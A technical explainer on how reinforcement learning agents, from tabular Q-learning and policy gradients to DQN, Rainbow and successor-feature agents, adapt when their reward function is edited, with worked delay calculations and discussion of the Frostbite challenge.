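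The same exploration barely slows the response to a cut in the corridor's reward. The agent still walks the corridor in 97.5% of episodes, so its 110 walks take about 113 episodes. Penalties on current behaviour therefore take effect much sooner than rewards for behaviour the agent has abandoned. In Jensen's simulations, a greedy agent's stored values late in training were close to correct along its usual route, but it had not learned the values of distant states that it rarely or never visited. If an edit makes one of those states attractive, the agent starts with no useful information about it.

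### Action probabilities under policy gradients

Policy gradient methods store the tendency to act directly. In the usual version, the agent has a number $\theta_a$, called a preference or logit, for each action, and the *softmax* function turns these numbers into probabilities:

$$\pi(a) = \frac{e^{\theta_a}}{\sum_b e^{\theta_b}}$$

Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, write the update for a problem with a single decision as

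$$\theta_a \leftarrow \theta_a + \eta\,\pi(a)\,\big[\,r(a) - \bar r\,\big]$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $r(a)$ is the average reward of the action and $\bar r$ is the average reward under the current policy. This version uses exact gradients, which means that the agent somehow knows the average reward of every action, including those it hardly ever takes. At the fork, such an agent would have no ten-move relay to wait for. It could still be very slow, because the update contains the factor $\pi(a)$. The less likely an action is, the less its preference can rise, however good the action has become.

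With two actions, the delay has a simple formula. Let $p$ be the probability of the better action and $\Delta$ its advantage in reward over the other. The better action's reward exceeds the average by $(1-p)\Delta$, so its preference rises by $\eta\Delta\,p(1-p)$ at each update, and the other preference falls by the same amount. Now let $L = \ln\frac{1-p}{p}$, the amount by which the worse action's preference is ahead. Each update reduces $L$ by $2\eta\Delta\,p(1-p)$. Since $p(1-p) = 1/(2 + e^{L} + e^{-L})$, treating the small updates as a continuous change gives the number of updates needed to bring $L$ to zero, where both actions have a probability of one half:

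$$t = \int_0^L \frac{2 + e^{l} + e^{-l}}{2\eta\Delta}\,dl = \frac{2L + e^{L} - e^{-L}}{2\eta\Delta}$$

After the edit to the corridor, the other branch is better by $\Delta = 1$, so a step size of $\eta = 0.1$ gives $\eta\Delta = 0.1$.

| Probability of the better branch at the edit | Updates to reach one half |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | about 540 |
| 0.001 | about 5,100 |
| 0.0001 | about 50,000 |

When $p$ is small, the term $e^L$ dominates, so the delay is roughly $1/(2\eta\Delta p)$. An action with one tenth the probability therefore takes about ten times as long to recover.

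The probability of the other branch at the time of the edit depends on how long the agent trained under the old rule. The corridor was better by 2 under that rule, so the same formula, run in the opposite direction with $\Delta = 2$, gives the number of updates it took to lower this probability from one half. It took about 270 updates to reach 0.01 and 25,000 to reach 0.0001. Because the new advantage is half the size of the old one, the agent needs twice as many updates to abandon the habit as it took to acquire it. Extra training does not slow a Q-learning agent with a constant learning rate in this way, because its stored value of 4 stays at 4 however often it walks the corridor.

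With more than two actions, the best one can become less likely before it recovers. Mei and colleagues simulated exact-gradient updates on three actions with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, starting from policies that put 94% of the probability on the worst action. When the best action started at 5% and the second best at 1%, the policy was close to optimal after 100 updates. When they swapped those two figures, the policy first moved towards the second-best action and took more than 7,000 updates to move away from it. A trained agent could be similarly slow to adapt if an edit makes a rare action the best and a slightly less rare one nearly as good.

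Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, proved a much more pessimistic result for decisions in sequence. They constructed a chain of states, with at most three actions in each, in which the time a state takes to learn is at least roughly the 1.5th power of the time taken by the state two places closer to the end. In the Q-learning corridor every extra move adds about ten walks to the delay. In this chain, extra length compounds it. For a discount factor $\gamma$ above 0.96 and a sufficiently large number of states $|\mathcal{S}|$, the method needs at least

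$$\frac{c_1}{\eta}\,|\mathcal{S}|^{\,2^{c_2/(1-\gamma)}}$$

updates to bring the average shortfall in value down to 0.07, with $c_1$ and $c_2$ as fixed positive constants. This holds although the agent starts with equal probabilities for all actions and uses exact gradients. Li and colleagues designed the chain to be difficult, so the bound describes what can happen and doesn't predict the delay in an ordinary game. An agent trained under an old reward starts from a less favourable place than theirs, however, since training has already made some actions unlikely.

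Sampling adds another difficulty, because a real agent receives rewards only for the actions it takes. With $p = 0.0001$, it tries the better branch about once in 10,000 episodes. Garg, Tosatto and colleagues (2021) call this condition sub-optimal saturation in *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies*, and name sudden changes in the environment as one cause. In one of their experiments, an agent chose among three actions with average rewards of 0, 0 and 1. It started with a preference of 10 for the first action and 0 for the others, which gave the first a probability above 99.99%. Over 1,000 steps, agents learned nothing with either the standard update or exact gradients.

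The standard sampled update changes each preference in proportion to $(R-b)(\mathbf{1}[a\text{ chosen}]-\pi(a))$, where $R$ is the reward received and $b$ is a *baseline*, a running estimate of the average reward. When one action has nearly all the probability, choosing it makes the second factor almost zero. Garg and colleagues drop $\pi(a)$, so only the chosen action's preference changes, by $\eta(R-b)$, where $\eta$ is the step size. At the fork, an agent that takes the corridor 99% of the time has a baseline close to 4 and now receives 1. With a step size of 0.1, the standard rule lowers the corridor's preference by about 0.003 on the first walk, and the modified rule lowers it by about 0.3.

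Garg and colleagues also tested the modified rule on MountainCar, a task in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. Halfway through 200,000 steps, they swapped the left and right actions. With the settings that had performed best before the swap, the modified agent recovered but the standard one did not. The critic, the part of the program that estimates returns, would have been predicting about −200 by then, so the much lower returns after the swap pushed the policy towards more even probabilities. The advantage was smaller on a second task, Acrobot. The swap changed the effects of actions rather than the reward rule, but it made the old policy bad as abruptly as a reward edit can. The method relies on returns falling below the critic's estimate. If the corridor keeps giving a reward of 4 and the neglected branch improves, the estimate is still correct and the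 policy gets no such push. An estimate that is too low can even make the modified rule settle prematurely on a bad action.

Other remedies keep the probabilities from becoming so small. *Entropy regularization* adds a bonus of strength $\tau$ for unpredictable choices. Mei and colleagues show that in a single decision the best policy under the bonus is the softmax of the rewards divided by $\tau$. If $\tau$ is 0.5 and the old rewards are 4 and 2, the probability of the worse branch settles at about 0.018, however long training lasts. By the formula above, it would then need fewer than 320 updates to reach one half after the edit, and the bonus speeds up the rise further. However, the agent keeps taking the worse branch some of the time. In the MountainCar and Acrobot tests, Garg and colleagues found that an entropy bonus did not seem to help the standard update, so the protection is less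 dependable with sampled rewards than the exact calculation suggests. The 2023 survey *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* describes a stronger penalty, called a log barrier, for policies that come close to excluding an action.

Natural policy gradients, which underlie algorithms such as PPO, rescale the update so that the factor $\pi(a)$ disappears. With two actions and exact gradients, $L$ then shrinks by $\eta\Delta$ at each update, so the example takes 46 updates from a starting probability of 0.01 and 92 from 0.0001. Li and colleagues contrast their exponential bound with the convergence of natural gradients, which does not depend on the number of states. Even with this rescaling, an agent that never samples the better branch has no experience of it to learn from.

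### Edits that leave the best policy unchanged

Some reward edits should not change behaviour. One is multiplying every reward by the same positive number. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) identified another in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, a study of *reward shaping*, which means adding extra rewards to guide an agent towards a goal. If the extra rewards are badly chosen, the agent may pursue them instead of the goal. In a case from 1998, a simulated cyclist that received a bonus on its way to a goal learned to ride in a loop and collect the bonus repeatedly.

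Ng and colleagues proved that a designer can avoid this by choosing any function $\Phi$ that gives each state a number, called its potential, and adding the reward

$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

for every move from $s$ to $s'$. Along a path, the potential that the agent gains on entering a state cancels against the potential it loses on leaving, and the discounted sum reduces to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

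If the potential is zero where episodes end, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, and that is the same for every action available at the start. Without discounting, a cyclist who rides in a loop gains nothing from the added reward. Ng and colleagues also showed that any added reward not derived from a potential in this way may change the best policy in some environment. Within a single environment, many more edits are harmless. For example, the corridor would still be the best choice if the reward at its exit were 3 instead of 4. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the result by describing all the reward transformations that preserve the best policies.

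Adding the same constant to every reward often changes which choice is best. Subtracting 0.3 per move, for example, lowers the total reward from 4 to 1 in the ten-move corridor and from 2 to 1.7 in the other branch, so the other branch becomes the better choice. The constant shifts all values equally, and so preserves their ranking, only when every course of action lasts equally long or when the task never ends and future rewards are discounted.

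A reward edit can temporarily change an agent's behaviour even when the best policy stays the same. If the engineer multiplies all the original rewards by a quarter, the corridor gives a reward of 1 and the other branch gives 0.5, so the corridor is still the better choice. For the first 110 walks, a greedy Q-learning agent has the same experience as it would if only the exit reward had been edited, because it never visits the other branch. It then leaves the corridor for that branch, whose stored value is still 2, receives a reward of 0.5, and lowers the stored value to 1.85. As the corridor's stored value continues to fall towards 1, the agent makes the wrong choice eleven times in all before the other branch's stored value drops below 1.

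Potential-based shaping can cause the same kind of disturbance. Suppose the fork has a potential of 3, every other state has a potential of zero, and the original rewards stay in place. Leaving the fork by either branch now subtracts 3 from the reward, so the correct values become 1 and −1. At first the agent updates only the corridor, whose stored value drops below 2 after 11 walks, and the agent takes the worse branch four times before the values settle in the right order. This happens because, as Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, a learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as a learner without them whose starting values include the potential. The potential therefore acts like a set of initial guesses for a new agent, but if the agent has already learned the right values, it acts like an error of size $\Phi$ in every state,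 which further training has to remove.

### What sets the speed

The size of an edit matters less than one might expect. At the fork, the one-step learner switches when the share of the old error that remains falls below

$$\frac{Q_{\text{other}} - Q_{\text{new}}}{Q_{\text{old}} - Q_{\text{new}}}$$

which is one third in the main example. If the exit paid 1.9 instead of 1, the corridor would be only slightly worse than the other branch, and the agent would need about 155 walks to leave it. If the exit paid 0, it would need 97, and a harsh penalty of −10 would still take about 70. A larger error makes each update larger, but it does not let the correction skip any of the ten moves. The old reward has a similarly mild effect, since an exit that used to pay 40 would raise the delay from 110 walks to about 170. (An agent that clips its rewards, as DQN does, may not register such differences at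 all.)

For policy gradients in problems with many states, Mei and colleagues give the full expression for the gradient, which the program multiplies by the step size:

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial \theta(s,a)} = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\;d(s)\;\pi(a\mid s)\;A(s,a)$$

Here $V$ is the expected return, $d(s)$ is the discounted share of time the agent spends in state $s$, and $A(s,a)$ is the *advantage*, the amount by which taking action $a$ there beats the policy's average. Each factor has a counterpart in value learning:

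| What affects the speed | Term in value learning | Term in policy gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Step size | $\alpha$ | $\eta$ |
| Distance from the changed reward | $k$, reduced by a larger $m$ or $\lambda$ | none with exact gradients; otherwise through the estimate of $A(s,a)$ |
| Visits to the state | $n$, the number of updates it receives | $d(s)$ |
| Probability of trying the better action | $\varepsilon/\lvert\mathcal{A}\rvert$ for a neglected action | $\pi(a\mid s)$ |
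| Size of the change | the gaps between old, new and alternative values | $A(s,a)$, or $\Delta$ with two actions |

The factors multiply in the policy gradient, so one very small factor is enough to stall learning. For example, a large advantage has little effect in a state the agent never enters. Many policy gradient programs also estimate the advantage from a learned value function. After a reward edit, their behaviour changes slowly both because the value function takes time to adjust and because the action probabilities take time to recover.

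These formulas describe agents with a separate entry for every state. A neural network uses the same weights for many states, so an update near the exit may also directly change the value at the fork, for better or worse. Watkins and Dayan warned that Q-learning may not converge with representations other than a table. Long training can also reduce a network's ability to learn new targets, which the formulas don't account for.

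## Atari agents tied to the game score, 2013 to 2017

DQN applies the Q-learning update to a neural network instead of a table. In the 2013 version, Mnih and colleagues passed each stack of four frames through two layers of image filters, with 16 filters in the first and 32 in the second. The result went to a layer of 256 units that feeds one output per action. The seven games had between 4 and 18 valid actions. With four actions, the network has about 677,000 weights, only about 1,000 of them in the final layer, which turns features of the picture into action values. In 2015 Mnih and a larger team published a revised DQN in *Nature*, trained on 49 games for 200 million frames each, twenty times as many as in 2013.

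In the revised version, the agent picks an action every fourth frame and the emulator repeats it in between, so a second of play has 60 frames and 15 agent steps. Suppose again that an engineer reverses the sign of the reward in Breakout and lets training continue. The new penalty passes through several parts of the training program before it changes the agent's play, and some of those parts can delay its effect for hours.

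### Edits that clipping hides

The 2015 program limited rewards to between −1 and 1. Because Atari scores are whole numbers, this gave the same result as the 2013 rule, which kept only each reward's sign. If the edited rewards are also whole numbers, an edit affects training only if it changes whether a reward is positive, negative or zero. The flipped sign in Breakout affects training, but many other edits don't. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) points out that a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can be worth 1,600 points and a pellet 25, yet DQN trains on a reward of 1 for either. Cutting that ghost's reward to 30 would not change DQN's training, while replacing it with a penalty of 30 would make DQN train on a penalty of 1.

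Van Hasselt and colleagues compared agents trained on clipped rewards with agents trained on unclipped rewards in 57 games. The unclipped agents used Pop-Art, a method that rescales the training targets to a standard range. In Ms. Pac-Man, the clipped agent treated ghosts and pellets alike, whereas the Pop-Art agent hunted ghosts and scored more. In Time Pilot, the Pop-Art agent went for a valuable mothership, but the clipped agent shot at anything that moved and scored more in the long run. The comparison shows that clipping can change what an agent learns to pursue, but it doesn't measure how an agent responds to an edit, because each agent learned under a single reward rule from the start.

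DQN also clips the temporal-difference error to between −1 and 1, so if the sign flip leaves a stored value wrong by 20, the error counts no more in the update than an error of 1. In the corridor, a harsh penalty shortened the delay somewhat, but this second clipping removes most of that advantage.

The reward function is only part of DQN's objective. In *Implementing the Deep Q-Network*, Roderick, MacGlashan and Tellex (2017) repeated the 2015 experiment on three games and found that much depended on treating the loss of a life as the end of the game during training, a detail the original paper mentions only briefly. With positive rewards, this gives the agent a strong incentive to avoid losing a life, because the training target then leaves out all the points it could still earn. If the sign of the reward is reversed, the agent has an incentive to lose a life, because the penalties stop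 as well. An engineer who edited only the reward to make an agent score less might end up with one that dies as early as it can.

### Old rewards in the memory

The 2015 agent's memory holds a million steps, so the last reward computed under the old rule stays there until the agent has taken a million new steps. That is four million frames, or about 18.5 hours at 60 frames a second. The emulator can run faster than a real console. Roderick and colleagues' program trained at about 985 frames a second, so on their hardware the wait would be about 68 minutes. Over those million steps, the agent makes 250,000 updates, each using 32 stored steps drawn at random. On average, half of these eight million draws return a reward from before the edit.

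The effect on behaviour follows from a simple average. Let $f$ be the share of the memory that dates from after the edit. If old and new steps cover the same situations in the same proportions, and nothing on the screen tells them apart, the network learns from the average reward

$$\tilde r = (1-f)\,r_{\text{old}} + f\,r_{\text{new}}$$

With the sign flipped, $r_{\text{new}} = -r_{\text{old}}$ and the average is $(1-2f)\,r_{\text{old}}$. Until half the memory is new, this is the old reward multiplied by a positive number, so the best policy stays the same. A network that fitted its memory perfectly would keep breaking bricks for a little over nine hours of play after the edit, even though each brick now brought a penalty. If the engineer had set the reward for bricks to zero, the average would stay positive until the last old step dropped out of memory, after 18.5 hours. A real network fits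 its memory imperfectly and could switch earlier or later.

*Relabelling* removes this delay by recomputing the stored rewards under the new rule before training resumes. Q-learning can use the relabelled steps even though an earlier policy produced them, because it is *off-policy*, meaning it can learn about one policy from another policy's actions.

To flip the sign, the program only has to multiply each stored reward by −1. Other edits may need information that the memory lacks. If the new rule rewards ghosts but not pellets, a stored reward of 1 doesn't show whether the agent ate a ghost or a pellet, so the program has to work that out from the stored frames. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes networks that learned to predict rewards from Atari frames. In Breakout the predictions stayed correct after the researchers removed the score display. In Seaquest the network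 had relied heavily on the display, and its predictions became much noisier without it, although an agent trained on them still performed fairly well. Frames can therefore be enough in some games, but not if the new rule depends on something that four small frames don't show, such as how many fish the player has caught since the level began, unless the program saved that too.

Even a perfectly relabelled memory contains only experience from the old policy, and skilled Breakout play includes few long stretches in which the paddle doesn't hit the ball. Emptying the memory is simpler but discards useful experience along with the old rewards. The network could then overfit to the few steps collected since. To avoid the same problem initially, the original program took 50,000 random steps before its first update.

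### A second copy of the network

The 2015 version computes its targets with an older copy of the network, called the *target network*. The program updates this copy to the current weights only at long intervals, which, as Roderick and colleagues explain, gives the network a stable target and enough time to fit it. After an edit, however, this slows the spread of the correction back through the corridor. The network can learn the new reward for the last move before the exit at once. Its target for the preceding move comes from the target network, which holds the old value until the next update, and the same delay recurs at each earlier move back to the fork.

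How long this takes depends on whether the interval between replacements is counted in agent steps or in updates. *An Information-Theoretic Optimality Principle for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes a DQN-style program that replaces the copy every 10,000 agent steps, or about 11 minutes of play. *UCB Exploration via Q-Ensembles* (2017) describes one that replaces it every 10,000 updates, or about 44 minutes, because there is one update for every four steps. The value at the fork, ten moves from the exit, would begin to change only after nine replacements, which take 100 minutes of play at the shorter interval and almost seven hours at the longer one. This delay overlaps with the one from the memory, so the two don't simply add up. Shared weights can shorten it if a correction near the exit also changes the value at the fork.

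### What the trained agent tries and what it can see

By the time of an edit, the agent has usually stopped exploring widely. In the 2013 experiments, random actions had fallen to 10%. As in the corridor, this matters little if the edit penalises something the agent already does, but it is a serious obstacle if the new reward requires different behaviour. In a game with 18 actions, the agent picks any particular action at random about once in 180 steps. A sequence of three particular actions, none of which the old policy would choose, comes up about once in 5.8 million steps, or 108 hours of play. The engineer can raise the exploration rate again, but the agent will then play poorly for a while.

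The edit leaves the image filters intact. A network that has learned to locate the ball and the paddle needs the same information to avoid bricks as to hit them, so retraining need not start from scratch. Rusu, Flennerhag and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning without Task Engineering*, found that trained agents had a head start on modified versions of their games in most cases, though those modifications changed the game and not just its reward. However, the network learned its features because they helped to predict the clipped score, so it may have no useful feature for an object that never affected the score.

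Measuring these effects also requires an unedited agent for comparison, because DQN's play fluctuates during training. Roderick and colleagues describe Breakout agents that average over 400 points and then, after more training, only about 200. They illustrate the cause with two actions whose true values are 2 and 3. A network that estimates these values at 0 and 1 picks the better action. If an update raises the first estimate to 2, the estimates are more accurate overall, but the network now picks the worse action. A drop in score after a reward edit could have the same cause.

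### The Frostbite challenge

In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, the cognitive scientists Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) made DQN's dependence on the score part of a wider criticism of deep learning. The article appeared in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* in 2017. Their main example was the Atari game Frostbite, in which the player jumps between moving ice floes. Each new floe earns points and adds a piece to an igloo, and the player has to reach the finished igloo before time runs out.

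"Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People" estimates that DQN trained on Frostbite for about 924 hours of play. The professional player in the 2015 comparison had about two hours of practice, and DQN scored less than 10% of what that player did. Later variants reached 83% and 96% of the professional's score, but the first of these was below 3.5% after two hours of play, compared with about 1.5% for random play. In an informal test, two of the paper's authors watched about two minutes of expert play on video, and both beat the professional's average of 4,335 points within 20 minutes of practice. The machine scores also depend on the test conditions. The variant at 96% scores 172% if each game begins with a random number of idle moves instead of a position taken from human play.

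All these figures are about learning one goal. Lake and colleagues then listed other goals that someone could adopt in Frostbite, among them:

- to get the lowest possible score, or to come as close as possible to 300 without going over;
- to survive as long as possible, or to die as quickly as possible;
- to catch as many fish as possible;
- to touch every ice floe on the screen exactly once;
- to beat a friend by a small margin, or to teach the friend to play.

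Lake and colleagues argued that people learn a model of the game and can use it for new goals with little or no retraining. They said that changing DQN's goal would have "devastating consequences on performance" unless someone retrained the network, but they report no experiment in which they gave DQN a new goal, with or without retraining.

A frozen network's play cannot change, so half of the claim hardly needs an experiment. Whether the result is devastating depends on the goal. A network that keeps collecting points would fail badly at getting the lowest score, but it might survive reasonably well, since scoring requires staying alive. The list also mixes two kinds of difficulty. An engineer could express the lowest score, a quick death or the number of fish as a reward and retrain the same network. Touching each floe exactly once requires a record of which floes the player has touched,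 which four frames may not contain, and beating a friend narrowly requires the friend's score. Without this information, DQN could fail at both goals even after long retraining, regardless of how quickly its behaviour adapts to a new reward. The article does not estimate how long retraining on the easier goals would take.

### Replies to the challenge

Botvinick, Barrett and colleagues (2017) at DeepMind, the company that built DQN, replied in the same journal with *Building Machines that Learn and Think for Themselves*. They agreed that humanlike intelligence needs models of the world, but wanted agents to learn those models instead of receiving them from a designer. They doubted that anyone could write down all the knowledge a person brings to a game like Frostbite, including knowledge of igloos, cold water, polar bears, lives and points. They also objected to treating DQN's need for large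 amounts of data as a fixed property of model-free learning, since newer methods had already reduced it considerably.

The comparison of 924 hours with two is weakened by the professional's prior knowledge. He or she had already spent a lifetime learning about objects, falling and cold water, while DQN started each game with random weights. *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) tested how much such knowledge matters by altering a game's graphics so that players could no longer rely on it. Some alterations raised the time people needed from 2 minutes to over 20. Even 20 minutes is far less than DQN's training time, so prior knowledge of this kind may explain only part of the gap. The experiment changed the game's appearance and kept the players' goal the same.

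People also receive their goals in words, so someone told to "get the lowest possible score" knows what to aim for before the first move. DQN takes no language input and can discover the change only through the rewards it collects. A person who had to infer the new goal from unexplained penalties would also need some experience. A fair comparison would require withholding the instruction from the person or building an agent that can accept one, as later work with language models does.

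None of this rebuts the claim about changed goals. Botvinick and colleagues did not dispute it and wrote that an agent needs to know how to use its models, especially when its goals may vary over time.

### Later Atari agents

The newer methods changed how fast Atari agents learn, but the reward still enters through the training target. Rainbow, a 2018 agent, combined several of these methods. *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay* (Fedus, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2020) lists four ways in which a widely used version of Rainbow differs from DQN. This version draws steps with large errors from memory more often, learns from returns over several steps, predicts a distribution of returns instead of a single average, and uses a different optimisation method. None of these changes adds the reward function to the network's inputs, so editing that function has no effect on a frozen Rainbow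 agent, just as it has none on a frozen DQN.

If training continues, the changes affect the delay. With a three-step return, the fork in the corridor would begin to change after three replacements of the target network instead of nine. Drawing steps with large errors more often should shorten the delay at first, because the new penalties don't match the stored values. But once those values have moved, steps with the old rewards produce the larger errors, and the agent would draw those steps more often.

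Fedus and colleagues compared memory sizes on 14 games while keeping one update per four steps. Rainbow's median score rose by 28.7% with a memory of ten million steps and fell by 31.9% with a memory of 100,000. After a reward edit, the larger memory would take about 185 hours of play to replace its old rewards, and the smaller one less than two. The larger memory therefore improves Rainbow's score under a fixed reward but slows its response to a new one, unless the engineer relabels the stored rewards. DQN gained almost nothing from the larger memory.

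Several later agents stopped clipping rewards. They usually compressed the training targets instead, so that large rewards still counted for more than small ones, as *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes. Agent57, one of these agents, succeeded on 57 games in 2020 with the help of what *Learning to Play* (2026) describes as a meta-controller. Cutting the reward for a ghost from 1,600 to 30 would affect the training of an agent with compressed targets.

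Top-performing agents now commonly make four or more updates per step of play, according to *Scalable Strategies for Continual Learning with Replay* (2025), compared with DQN's one update every four steps. This lets them learn much more from the same amount of play, but it does not clear the replay memory any sooner, because old steps leave only when new ones arrive. With a memory of a million steps and no relabelling of stored rewards, an agent making four updates per step would make four million updates before the last of the old rewards was gone, compared with 250,000 for DQN.

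## Agents that take the reward as an input, 1993 to 2026

None of the Atari agents' networks takes the reward as an input, so a new reward can change their behaviour only through training. Training is slow partly because these agents store each value as a single number. The value of 4 at the fork of the corridor combines two facts, that the corridor leads to the exit and that the exit gives 4. An agent that stores only the combined number cannot correct the second fact separately.

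### Storing visits instead of values

In 1993 Peter Dayan proposed keeping the two facts apart. His *successor representation* is a table of expected future visits. For an agent in state $s$ that follows policy $\pi$, the entry for another state $s'$ is

$$M^\pi(s,s') = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\,\mathbf{1}[s_t=s'] \,\Big|\, s_0=s\Big]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[s_t=s']$ is 1 if the agent is in $s'$ at time $t$ and 0 otherwise. A second table holds the reward $r(s')$ of each state. The value of a state is then the number of expected visits multiplied by the rewards:

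$$V^\pi(s) = \sum_{s'} M^\pi(s,s')\,r(s')$$

This is the ordinary return with its terms regrouped. To choose an action, the agent needs either a one-step model of where each action leads or a separate row of expected visits for each action.

Suppose the corridor agent keeps a row for each action. After training, its row for entering the corridor contains a 1 for the exit and a 0 for the end of the other branch, so the corridor's value is $1\times4+0\times2=4$. The other branch has a value of 2. The engineer then changes the exit's entry in the reward table from 4 to 1. The next time the agent reaches the fork, it calculates a value of 1 for the corridor and 2 for the other branch, and takes the other branch. The one-step Q-learning agent needed 110 walks to reach the same decision.

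The agent has done much of that work in advance. It learns the visits with a temporal-difference rule, which Jensen writes in the same form as the rule for values:

$$M(s_t,s') \leftarrow M(s_t,s') + \alpha\big[\mathbf{1}[s_t=s'] + \gamma M(s_{t+1},s') - M(s_t,s')\big]$$

The rule treats a visit to $s'$ as if it were a reward of 1, so the information that the corridor leads to the exit spreads back by one move per walk. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a table that starts empty, the entry at the fork has reached only 0.67 after 110 walks. But the agent has to learn where the corridor leads only once, however often the engineer edits the reward afterwards.

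The separation helps even if the engineer changes only the external rule and not the agent's reward table. The agent then has to learn the new reward by receiving it. With the same learning rate, the table's entry for the exit falls below 2 after 11 walks. The value at the fork falls at the same time because the agent calculates it from that entry.

### Where the stored visits mislead

The visits depend on the policy the agent followed while learning them. Suppose the corridor ends in a second choice, between exit A, which gives 4, and exit B, which gives nothing. The trained agent always turns to A, so its row for entering the corridor contains a 1 for A and a 0 for B. The engineer then changes the rewards to 1 for A and 6 for B, and leaves the short branch at 2. The best plan is now to walk the corridor and turn to B, but the agent calculates $1\times1+0\times6=1$ for the corridor and takes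 the short branch.

The agent would choose correctly at the second choice, because its row for turning to B contains a 1 for B, but it never gets there, because its row at the first fork is still based on turning to A. Some exploration during training would barely help. If the agent had turned to B in 5% of its walks, the corridor would have a calculated value of 1.25, and the agent would enter it only if B gave more than 21. To correct the row, the agent would have to walk the corridor again and pass the changed prediction back one move at a time.

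The same problem explains why Jensen's simulated agent kept turning right when a large reward appeared in the bottom left corner. In Jensen's other simulation, where the goal moved, the old visits were a good enough starting point. The successor agent and the temporal-difference agent both started with a one-step model of the grid, so that model cannot explain why only the successor agent adapted rapidly.

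If people relied on a stored table of expected visits, as in the successor representation, they should adjust more easily to a changed reward than to a changed route, since a changed route makes every row that includes it wrong. Momennejad and colleagues found this pattern in 2017, in a simple task with a sequence of two-way choices. An agent with only cached values should be slow to adjust to both kinds of change, and a perfect planner that has learned of the change should be quick to adjust to both. The finding fits the successor representation, as Jensen notes, but a planner that found new routes harder to learn than new rewards would show the same difference. Some evidence from brain recordings also fits the successor representation. Place cells in the hippocampus fire when an animal is in a particular location, and their firing changes near a newly inserted barrier. A table of expected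 visits would change there too, because the animal can no longer pass quickly from one side to the other.

### Several policies to choose from

A table of visits is impractical for a robot or a video game, which has far too many states. Barreto and colleagues replaced the states with features in 2017. Their method starts from a function $\phi$ that describes each step with $d$ numbers, such as a robot's forward speed and the height of its body, and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of these numbers:

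$$r(s,a,s') = \phi(s,a,s')^\top w$$

The *successor features* $\psi^\pi(s,a)$ are the discounted totals of each feature that the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ and then follows $\pi$. Multiplying them by the weights gives the action's value:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \psi^\pi(s,a)^\top w$$

An engineer who wants a running robot to move backwards can reverse the sign of the weight on forward speed. If the new reward comes as a formula or a set of examples, a least-squares fit of the rewards to the features gives $w$. The stored successor features then correctly show that the old behaviour, running forwards, is now very bad. They do not show how well the robot could do by running backwards, because the old policy never did so.

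To deal with this, Barreto and colleagues trained several policies on different rewards and stored the successor features of each. For a new reward, the agent evaluates all of them and takes the action with the highest value under any:

$$\pi_{\text{GPI}}(s) \in \arg\max_a\,\max_i\,\psi^{\pi_i}(s,a)^\top w$$

This rule is called *generalised policy improvement*. If the stored features are exact and the reward is a weighted sum of them, the rule comes with a guarantee for every state and action:

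$$Q^{\pi_{\text{GPI}}}(s,a) \ge \max_i Q^{\pi_i}(s,a)$$

The combined policy is at least as good as the best stored policy, and it can be better because the agent can switch between policies from one state to the next. In the corridor example, suppose the agent has also learned a policy that turns to B. Under the new rewards, entering the corridor is worth 1 with the first policy and 6 with the second, so the agent enters and turns to B at the end.

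The guarantee compares the agent with its own stored policies and not with the best possible policy. If none of them ever turned to B, the agent would make the same mistake as before. Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, bound the largest shortfall from the best policy by a sum of three errors:

$$C_1\min_i\lVert w-w_i\rVert \;+\; C_2\lVert r-\phi^\top w\rVert \;+\; C_3\max_i\lVert\psi^{\pi_i}-\tilde\psi_i\rVert$$

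The first term is the distance between the new weights and the nearest weights used in training. The second is the part of the reward that the features cannot express. The third is the error in the learned successor features $\tilde\psi_i$. The $C$s are positive constants. Training more policies can reduce the first term, but the agent then has to evaluate more policies each time it acts.

### Goals as inputs

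A network can also learn to generalise across tasks, if the task is one of its inputs. In 2015 Schaul and colleagues described *universal value functions*, which estimate $Q(s,a,g)$, the value of an action in a state when the agent's goal is $g$. In the simplest case the goal is a state, and the reward is 1 for reaching it and 0 elsewhere. The training target is the one that DQN uses, with the goal added:

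$$y = r_g + \gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a',g)$$

During training, the program keeps changing the goal, so the network learns which actions suit which goals. Afterwards, a user can freeze the weights, supply a different goal, and see different behaviour at the next step. The agent is as model-free as DQN, so an agent can be model-free and still change its behaviour immediately.

An agent that has learned little rarely reaches its goal, and it learns almost nothing from an attempt that earns only zeros. *Hindsight relabelling*, which Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced in 2017, makes use of these failures. Suppose a robot arm tries to push a puck to one spot on a table and the puck stops at another. The program stores the attempt with its original goal and a reward of 0. It then stores the same moves again, with the place where the puck stopped as the goal, and recomputes the reward. The second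 record describes a success, so Q-learning can learn from it.

Hindsight relabelling is the same operation that an engineer performs when relabelling DQN's memory after a reward edit, except that it happens throughout training and for many goals. The network learns about outcomes the agent reached by accident, before anyone sets them as goals, but it learns nothing from relabelling about outcomes that no attempt has produced.

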